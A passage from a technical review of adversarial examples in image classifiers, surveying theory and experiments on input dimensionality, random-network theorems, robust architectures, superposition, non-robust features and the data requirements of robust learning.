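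Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for whole networks before training. With d input values, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d, so a fixed change per pixel has a larger effect in a larger image. The number of layers, their widths and the choice between convolutional and fully connected layers make almost no difference. By this rule, an untrained network for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels is seven times as sensitive to a given change per pixel as one for images of 32 by 32.

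The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, regardless of the weights.
- No path through the network visits the same layer twice.
- Every weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections entering its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated.

The last three assumptions hold by design before training, but training breaks them. The theorem also does not cover residual networks such as ResNet, because their shortcut connections do not have the required variance. Average pooling, which merges neighbouring values, makes the gradient smaller than the theorem predicts.

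Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size and attacked them with PGD, limiting perturbations to about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. After training, the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

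This experiment comes close to changing the network while holding the task fixed, because the enlarged images contain no new information. A network could average each block of copies and then do what the small-image network does. An ℓ∞ attack can shift a block's average by no more than ε, so this network would be as robust as the original. A network without the extra vulnerability therefore exists at every size, but ordinary training did not produce it. Strong adversarial training apparently produced something similar, because the effect of image size weakened and eventually disappeared. Networks at all four sizes then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

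Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, disputed the link with input size. They argue that the earlier experiments were confounded by batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of training images. They enlarged MNIST images and trained networks with two hidden layers, some with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracy under the same iterated attack.

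| Image width in pixels | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without weight decay, networks with batch normalisation scored about 40 points lower at every image size than those without it. Scores still fell as images got larger when batch normalisation was left out, as the second column shows. Weight decay stopped this decline, at least between widths of 56 and 84, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent relationship between input size and vulnerability.

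The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also found that regularisation could remove the dependence on input size. In both sets of experiments, larger inputs made networks more vulnerable unless the training constrained them in some way.

Ordinary networks trained on larger photographs with real extra detail were easier to fool, but by less than the √d rule predicts. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* shrank photographs of 30 kinds of food to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks at each size. It measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. As the images grew, the square root of this figure fell by a factor of 2.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50, from 0.94 to 0.33 on the 0–255 scale. The √d rule predicts a factor of 6.25 if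 the logit gaps stay the same. For the other three ordinary networks, the factor was between 2.6 and 5.3.

Attacking larger images took a smaller change per pixel but a larger total change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the change rose from about 0.41 to 0.91 for the ResNet-50, because the larger image has 39 times as many values.

The task also mattered. On a second dataset, where networks had to identify which of ten AI image generators had made a picture, the per-pixel factor ranged from 2.9 to 11.5. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* suggests that the effect may be stronger when the classes differ only in weak cues.

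### Networks that have learned nothing

A separate line of theory studies networks with random weights and no training at all. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider fully connected ReLU networks with a single output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve, the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x with d values and nearly every draw of the weights, they prove that a change with a Euclidean length of about

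‖x‖ / √d

reverses the sign, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is 1.8%, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is 0.26%. An attacker who follows the gradient in small enough steps will find the change.

The proofs make the gap-over-sensitivity rule rigorous. In the version from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, the argument has four steps:

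1. The output at x is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign reverses.

Neither a nor C grows with the size of the image, but the image's length as a vector grows as √d. The change needed is therefore a smaller fraction of that length in larger images.

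Later theorems covered more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) drops the requirement that layers narrow and assumes only that no layer is exponentially wider than another. It attributes the result to random ReLU networks being very close to linear over short distances, which supports part of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, found a short proof based on rotations. It is easiest to follow for a network whose units are odd functions, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output:

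1. The input has several channels at each position, as a colour image has red, green and blue. Rotating these channels does not change the statistics of a random first layer.
2. A random network applied to a fixed input therefore behaves like a fixed network applied to a randomly rotated input.
3. Because the network is odd, half of the rotations give a positive output and half a negative one.
4. In many dimensions, almost every rotation is very close to some rotation in the opposite half, so a small rotation is enough to reverse the sign.

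The proof again uses concentration of measure, but applies it to the random weights rather than the images, so it needs no assumption about how images are distributed in the input space. For odd units, only the first layer has to be random, and there can be any number of later layers. Daniely proves a similar result for convolutional ReLU networks of any width and fixed depth. Neither proof shows how to find the perturbation.

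*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* filled that gap in 2026. It proves that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the output. For typical inputs, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d now counts every input value. This is essentially the smallest change that could work, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a limit on how fast their widths grow, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants.

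The convolutional theorems are hard to apply to photographs because a colour photograph has only three input channels. Daniely's bound shrinks as the number of input channels grows, and with three it would allow a perturbation longer than the image itself, so it guarantees nothing. The 2026 theorem likewise requires the number of channels to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, both in the input and in every later layer.

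Even so, such results limit what the training data can explain. Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. An untrained network has seen no data, so misleading patterns in the data cannot cause its fragility, though they may still explain why training fails to remove it.

The theorems are about random networks, so they do not show that trained networks must be fragile. A random network is not accurate, so changing the sign of its output is not really an error, and trained weights are far from random. Adversarial training usually starts from the same kind of random weights and produces a much more robust network. Daniely and Schacham also tested ordinarily trained networks, with two to eight layers, that distinguished odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so that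 ‖x‖/√d was 1, and gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units for most of 1,000 images.

### Searching for a robust architecture

If architecture matters after training, some designs should be more robust than others under the same training procedure. Cubuk and colleagues looked for such designs with neural architecture search, in which a program proposes a design, trains a small network with it, and uses the network's score to propose better designs. The search trained each network for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with half of every batch adversarially perturbed. The network's score was its accuracy on 5,000 other images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8.

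In the first search, the attack during training was the one-step least-likely-class attack. The results for 9,360 trial networks showed three patterns:

- Accuracy under attack was only weakly correlated with the number of parameters.
- It was strongly correlated with clean accuracy.
- Among networks with a clean accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack still varied over a range of 22 percentage points.

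A few extreme designs account for the 22-point spread. The standard deviation in this group was only 2.6 points, so most of the designs were about equally robust. These networks also faced one-step attacks in both training and testing, a combination that often rewards gradient masking. Some of the spread may therefore reflect differences in gradient masking.

The second search is better evidence because it used PGD during training, although it still scored the trial networks with FGSM. Cubuk and colleagues enlarged the winning design, trained it for 100 epochs and compared it with a design from a search for clean accuracy. After the same PGD training, the new design was 17 points more accurate against PGD attacks with a budget of 8. Its advantage did not come from size, since it had 3.5 million parameters and the other design had 4.9 million.

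Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, the gain was smaller:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD | PGD from an independently trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Best design from the second search | 93.2% | 63.6% | 50.1% | 75.0% |

The two networks were equally accurate under white-box PGD, and the new one was much more accurate on clean images. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Their network lost another four points of accuracy when the attack took twenty steps, and Cubuk and colleagues do not report a comparable test.

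Some correlation with clean accuracy is expected, because a network that misclassifies a clean image usually misclassifies the attacked version too. A design that learns quickly will also do better on both kinds of image after only 10 epochs of training. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that larger networks looked more robust in earlier work because they were also more accurate.

Under ordinary training, the relationship can run the other way. Galloway and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial examples and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 2:

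| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, no batch normalisation | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| VGG, 8 layers, batch normalisation | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, one batch-normalisation layer | 94.6% | 20.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, full batch normalisation | 95.9% | 14.9% |

More accurate networks were less robust. Adding batch normalisation to the small VGG network lowered its accuracy under attack by 17 points and raised its accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the loss of robustness, at least on ImageNet, where the networks with batch normalisation were also less robust to adversarial examples built on other networks.

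Such large differences are consistent with Cubuk and colleagues' claim that all architectures share one form of error curve, because that claim is only about the exponent. They conclude that architecture "plays an important role in adversarial robustness". The search also used a budget of 8, far above the range in which they had observed the common curve.

### Does robustness require a larger network?

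The weak correlation with parameter count seems to conflict with a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider n training inputs with d values each, scaled to a length of about 1, whose labels contain some random noise. If a network with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise should allow, then somewhere its output must change at a rate of at least about

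√(n · d / p)

When inputs have many dimensions, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value at most of them, so it is extremely unlikely to match many random labels. A network with few parameters can represent only a limited variety of functions, so it is unlikely that any of the slowly changing ones will fit the labels.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n · d is about 154 million. If we ignore the theorem's constants, a network with 3.5 million parameters must have a sensitivity of at least 6.6 somewhere, and the bound falls to 1 only at 154 million parameters. The real requirement is probably lower, because the theorem assumes inputs that vary in all d dimensions, and photographs vary in far fewer.

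The bound is compatible with the search results because it gives a necessary condition for low sensitivity, not a sufficient one. A large network can have low sensitivity, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce one that does. Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 79 million parameters was slightly more robust than an earlier one with 267 million. Designs also differ in more than size, and the trial networks in the search were all fairly small.

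### Convolutional networks and a transformer

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* allows a rough comparison between architecture families. It tested three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP, a vision transformer. A transformer splits the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The table shows the mean squared change per pixel that fooled each network on 90% of the food photographs at 64 pixels per side. The figures are in millionths, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and higher figures mean more robustness.

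| Network | Ordinary training | Denoising before classification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 12.5 | 18.3 | 47.1 |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 | 15.3 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 316 |
| CLIP | 4.0 | 60.4 | 6.6 |

Architecture made much more difference once the networks had trained to resist attacks. The three convolutional networks were almost equally fragile after ordinary training, but after adversarial training, ResNet-50 tolerated a mean squared change about eight times as large as EfficientNet did.

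CLIP looks worst in two columns and best in the third, but this is not a fair test of transformers because CLIP was trained on a different collection of images and captions, and its encoder stayed frozen, so adversarial training could adjust only the small classifier on top. It also resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. No design was the most robust on every task. In the test with AI-generated images, the most robust network was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels per side, an EfficientNet at 256 and the CLIP classifier at 400.

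### Features that share dimensions

Another architectural explanation concerns how a network stores features. A feature is a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

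Overlapping features interfere, because activating one also slightly activates the others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, and the network can learn negative offsets that suppress the small false signals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attacker can activate many overlapping features together, so that the false signals add up and overwhelm the offsets. The effect can build up from layer to layer.

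Suppose a network spreads 100 features of equal length evenly over 20 units. The squared overlaps of any one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. If we ignore the offsets and the ReLU, the best attack of a given length therefore moves that feature's output √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it could if every feature had its own dimension.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature was present ranged from 100% to 10%, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They attacked each network with a perturbation one-tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs.

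Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, so this first experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect the change in inputs to bias the experiment against their result, because fewer active features should make a network harder to attack.

They also tested the reverse effect by adversarially training networks on the same kinds of data, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features in an ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much on average as those in a robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount, though adversarial training may also work in some other way.

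The evidence for real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can measure superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on the internal values of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either without attacks or against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's values using a few entries from a large dictionary of features, which should be harder when features overlap more. With the same number of entries, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks.

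Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for this result, but another explanation is plausible. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, and simpler internal values may be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also changed robustness and observed superposition, so their experiment cannot show that reducing superposition would make a ResNet18 more robust.

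Another test counted the dictionary features active in the network's last stage. The average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, as the interference account predicts, but only to 128 under FGSM. If FGSM fooled the network on many of these images, activating extra features at that stage cannot be necessary for a successful attack.

Neurons that each respond mainly to one concept would not refute the hypothesis, because their weak responses to other concepts can add up. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to one concept and 0.1 to each of 99 others. An attacker who exploits all 99 weak responses together has a combined leverage of √(99 × 0.01), or about 0.995, almost as much as through the main response. Yet the neuron looks easy to interpret, because its main response is ten times as strong as any other. Evidence against interference would have to show that the weak responses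 are absent, or too few to have a large combined effect.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and take seriously the possibility that it is the main one. That possibility is hard to reconcile with results from simpler systems. Goodfellow and colleagues report that FGSM at a budget of 0.25 gave a classifier with no hidden layers an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, and such a classifier has no layer in which to compress features. Untrained networks are also fragile, although they have not learned any features to store. If the overlap between random weights also counted as interference, the term would describe sensitivity in general without explaining where it comes from.

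## What do the training data contribute?

Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples before they have seen any data, and ordinary training leaves them vulnerable, perhaps partly because of the training data. The data may contain predictive patterns that are easy to reverse, and may have too few images or too many wrong labels for a network to learn a robust rule.

### Useful features that break easily

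The best-known explanation of this kind comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they measure a feature in two ways:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

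robust usefulness = average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over allowed δ ]

A feature is useful if its average correlation with the correct class is clearly positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can alter the inputs enough to push that average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose the first pixel of every image is either +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the label 90% of the time, while the second is either +0.01 or −0.01 and always matches. After the second pixel is multiplied by 100 to put both on the same scale, the first has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second has a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can change each original pixel by 0.02 lowers the first pixel's usefulness only to 0.78, but lowers the second's to −1 because the rescaling also multiplies the attacker's change by 100. A classifier trained only for accuracy would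 rely on the second pixel and be easy to fool.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. They adversarially trained a network and recorded the values in its last layer before the logits for each training image.
2. For each of these images, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
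3. They changed the starting image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same last-layer values as the first image.
4. They gave the result the first image's label.

Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of it did not predict the label. The new images therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, which gave a "non-robust" training set. They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and attacked them on the original test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

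| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a partly robust network, which is good evidence that the data matter. But the network was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and the benefit shrinks further under ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Another replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), found that training on robust images raised accuracy under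 PGD from 3.7% to 42.2% at 3/255, but only from 0.7% to 2.0% at the usual budget of 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on images that all looked mislabelled. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then used that class as its label. In one version they chose the class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which every cat became a "deer", for example. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, so a person would still see a cat. New networks trained on these images then classified the original test images:

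| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. In the fixed-rule version, a network that learned only from the visible content would classify every real cat as a deer and score zero. The networks did much better, so they must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

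The random version is weaker evidence, because an attack can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-version images using only provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the real test set. When trained on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features do not explain the fixed-rule result.

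Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a network for two epochs, reaching 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A second network, trained on those images with the first network's wrong predictions as labels, scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels had passed on what the first network had learned.

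Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, accept much of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. But this works only if the first network's features are useful on real images, as they had claimed. Their experiment also shows that a change too faint to notice can carry enough of this information to train a classifier.

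Gorton and Lewis explain the same result through superposition. They argue that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, so the result does not establish how networks store these features.

Adversarial examples can also arise without useful features. When Cubuk and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels, there were no useful features left to learn, robust or non-robust, but the error curve kept the same form. This result is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who state that vulnerability can also arise in other ways.

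### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that such examples also exist for networks trained on real labels. The method attacks one CIFAR-10 network while using ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep the perturbation free of shared features. Each step moves the image so as to lower the sum of two losses:

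loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the true class

The resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but a newly trained network chose the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time. The figures for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of image:

| Training images | Accuracy on true test labels | Accuracy on shifted test labels |
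|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In the right-hand column, an answer is correct if it follows the fixed rule, such as "deer" for a cat. The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the rule from their visible content and almost nothing from the perturbations. So these adversarial examples contain hardly any information about real members of the target class.

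Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite for their images. Under Nakkiran's ℓ2 attack, the perturbations had slightly more influence than the visible content (33.2% against 27.3%), so which has more influence depends on the attack.

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, how common is each? Crawford and colleagues estimated this in 2026 with a score based on four extra networks, trained in the same way as the attacked one but from different random weights. They measured how much each attack changed the average output of the four, then divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the extra networks see a real change of class. A score near 0 means that the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues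 call an adversarial bug. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, with budgets on the 0–255 scale:

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
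| Adversarially trained | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs were common at small budgets, and features became predominant as the budget grew. Cubuk and colleagues measured their CIFAR-10 error curve only up to a budget of 1, a range in which most successful attacks had low scores. That may be why shuffling the labels did not change the curve's form.

However, the score may overstate the number of bugs at small budgets. A weak attack could move an image along a real feature just far enough to cross one network's boundary, while hardly affecting the others. At large budgets, the score may overstate the role of the data, because networks with the same architecture and training could share quirks that the data did not cause.

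Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses can change separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much. At a budget of 1, this method cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at 0.013 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

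The score may also explain the disappointing results with the robust dataset. When Crawford and colleagues ran attacks at 8/255 on a network trained on this dataset, only 9.6% of the successful ones scored below 0.1. They conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had suggested that this could happen because a robust feature, such as a dog's face, contains small predictive details, such as the nose, that a network can rely on instead. If so, it may be impossible to remove non-robust features from a dataset without also removing the robust features that contain them.

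### Are the features real?

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using supervised learning and three methods that do not use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs to different versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
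- Diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust images was 0.645 for supervised learning, 0.141 for the diffusion model and 0.074 for contrastive learning.

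Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

That conclusion depends on a stricter definition of usefulness than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who require only that features help a supervised classifier with new images. These features still do. The test also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. Each non-robust image looks like a random starting image with a small perturbation, and training without labels does little to preserve that perturbation, the only part of the image that predicts the label. The results do show that which fragile features a network learns depends on the training objective as well as the data.

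### Why robust learning can need more examples

Discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each image, so a robust classifier may need more images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple model with two classes. Images in one class have mean θ, and images in the other have mean −θ. Each of the d pixels has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and θ has length √d, so a typical pixel of θ is about 1 in size.

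A single labelled example x gives a linear classifier with weights w = y · x. With 10,000 pixels, every pixel of θ equal to +1 or −1, and σ = 5, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal. But the signals add up across pixels while the noise largely cancels out. A new image scores 10,000 on the correct side of the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

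An attacker can exploit the noise in every weight at once. A change of ε per pixel moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

| Training examples averaged | Noise in each weight | Sum of absolute weights | ε that cancels a typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 40,700 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 10,100 | 0.99 |

The 99 extra examples barely change clean accuracy, but they make the classifier about four times as robust, close to the maximum of 1.

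In general, if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1% at a fixed small ε, averaging needs a number of examples proportional to

ε² · √d

No other learning method can do much better. When σ is of the order of d^(1/4), Schmidt and colleagues prove that every method trained on fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has a robust error close to one half. In the proof, the examples give a best estimate of θ, and when there are few of them, every pixel of this estimate is smaller than ε. An attacker can then subtract the estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. A classifier that has only these examples to learn from can't tell the altered classes apart, so it can do no better than guess.

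The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every pixel is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any attack that changes each pixel by less than 1, and one example can again be enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

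An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

Schmidt and colleagues' theory is about errors on new images. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the shuffled-label result, which concerns errors on memorised training images.

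### More images, real and generated

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which the number of examples needed for robustness grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each input has a set of large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for every combination of their values.

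A classifier that reads the tiny coordinate has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table instead. With 22 large coordinates, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy when averaged over all possible tables, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

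To see whether CIFAR-10 has a similar structure, Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a robust one on different subsets of these components. The robust network was 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs cannot change by more than its input does. This makes its robustness easy to certify, which they did for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14).

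| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold just 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy on test images. The robust network could certify only 9% of its images, even in training. These results are probably the clearest evidence that photographs contain useful, non-robust features, because constructing the images did not require a trained network. They also avoid Nakkiran's objection that Ilyas and colleagues define a feature so broadly that every dataset has non-robust ones.

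Prach and Lampert then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation on the same data helped much less. The robust network trained on all components certified 93% of its training images but only 62% of test images, so lack of capacity was not the problem.

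Labelled photographs are expensive to collect, but Prach and Lampert cite an argument by Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) that unlabelled images are enough, because an ordinary network can label them. Its labels should be fairly accurate as long as nobody has tampered with the images, and a second network can then use them for robust training.

A diffusion model can also generate new training images. Prach and Lampert used a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy kept rising as the training set grew beyond the original 50,000 images. The gains for their 1-Lipschitz networks eventually shrank, perhaps because the networks were too small or the generated images were not good enough. Another team, with a more carefully designed set-up and a million generated images, trained a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% certified accuracy. That team filtered its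 images with a model trained on 940 million others, so its result relied indirectly on outside data.

More data of the same kind may not be enough to close the remaining gap. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that a training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical test image to have a training image within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need roughly that many images to be robust. Networks can generalise from far fewer images, but only if they learn which differences between images to ignore.

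### Memorised mistakes

Wrong labels can also do damage out of proportion to their number. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any classifier that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In a simple version of the theorem, the data form N equally common clusters, each inside a ball of radius ρ and with a single true class. Each training label is wrong with probability η.

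1. A training example falls in a given cluster and has a wrong label with probability η/N.
2. The probability that m examples include no such case is at most exp(−mη/N).
3. If m is at least (N/η) · ln(N/p), then with probability 1 − p every cluster contains a mislabelled example.
4. The classifier has memorised these examples, so it gives the wrong answer at each of them.
5. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can move every input to a wrong answer.

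With 1,000 clusters, 1% wrong labels and p = 1%, about 1.15 million examples are enough. The classifier could still have almost no clean error if it were wrong only at the mislabelled points.

The theorem alone probably explains little about photographs, because most test images have no training image within the usual perturbation budget, let alone a mislabelled one. But memorising a wrong label may also change a network's predictions for more distant images.

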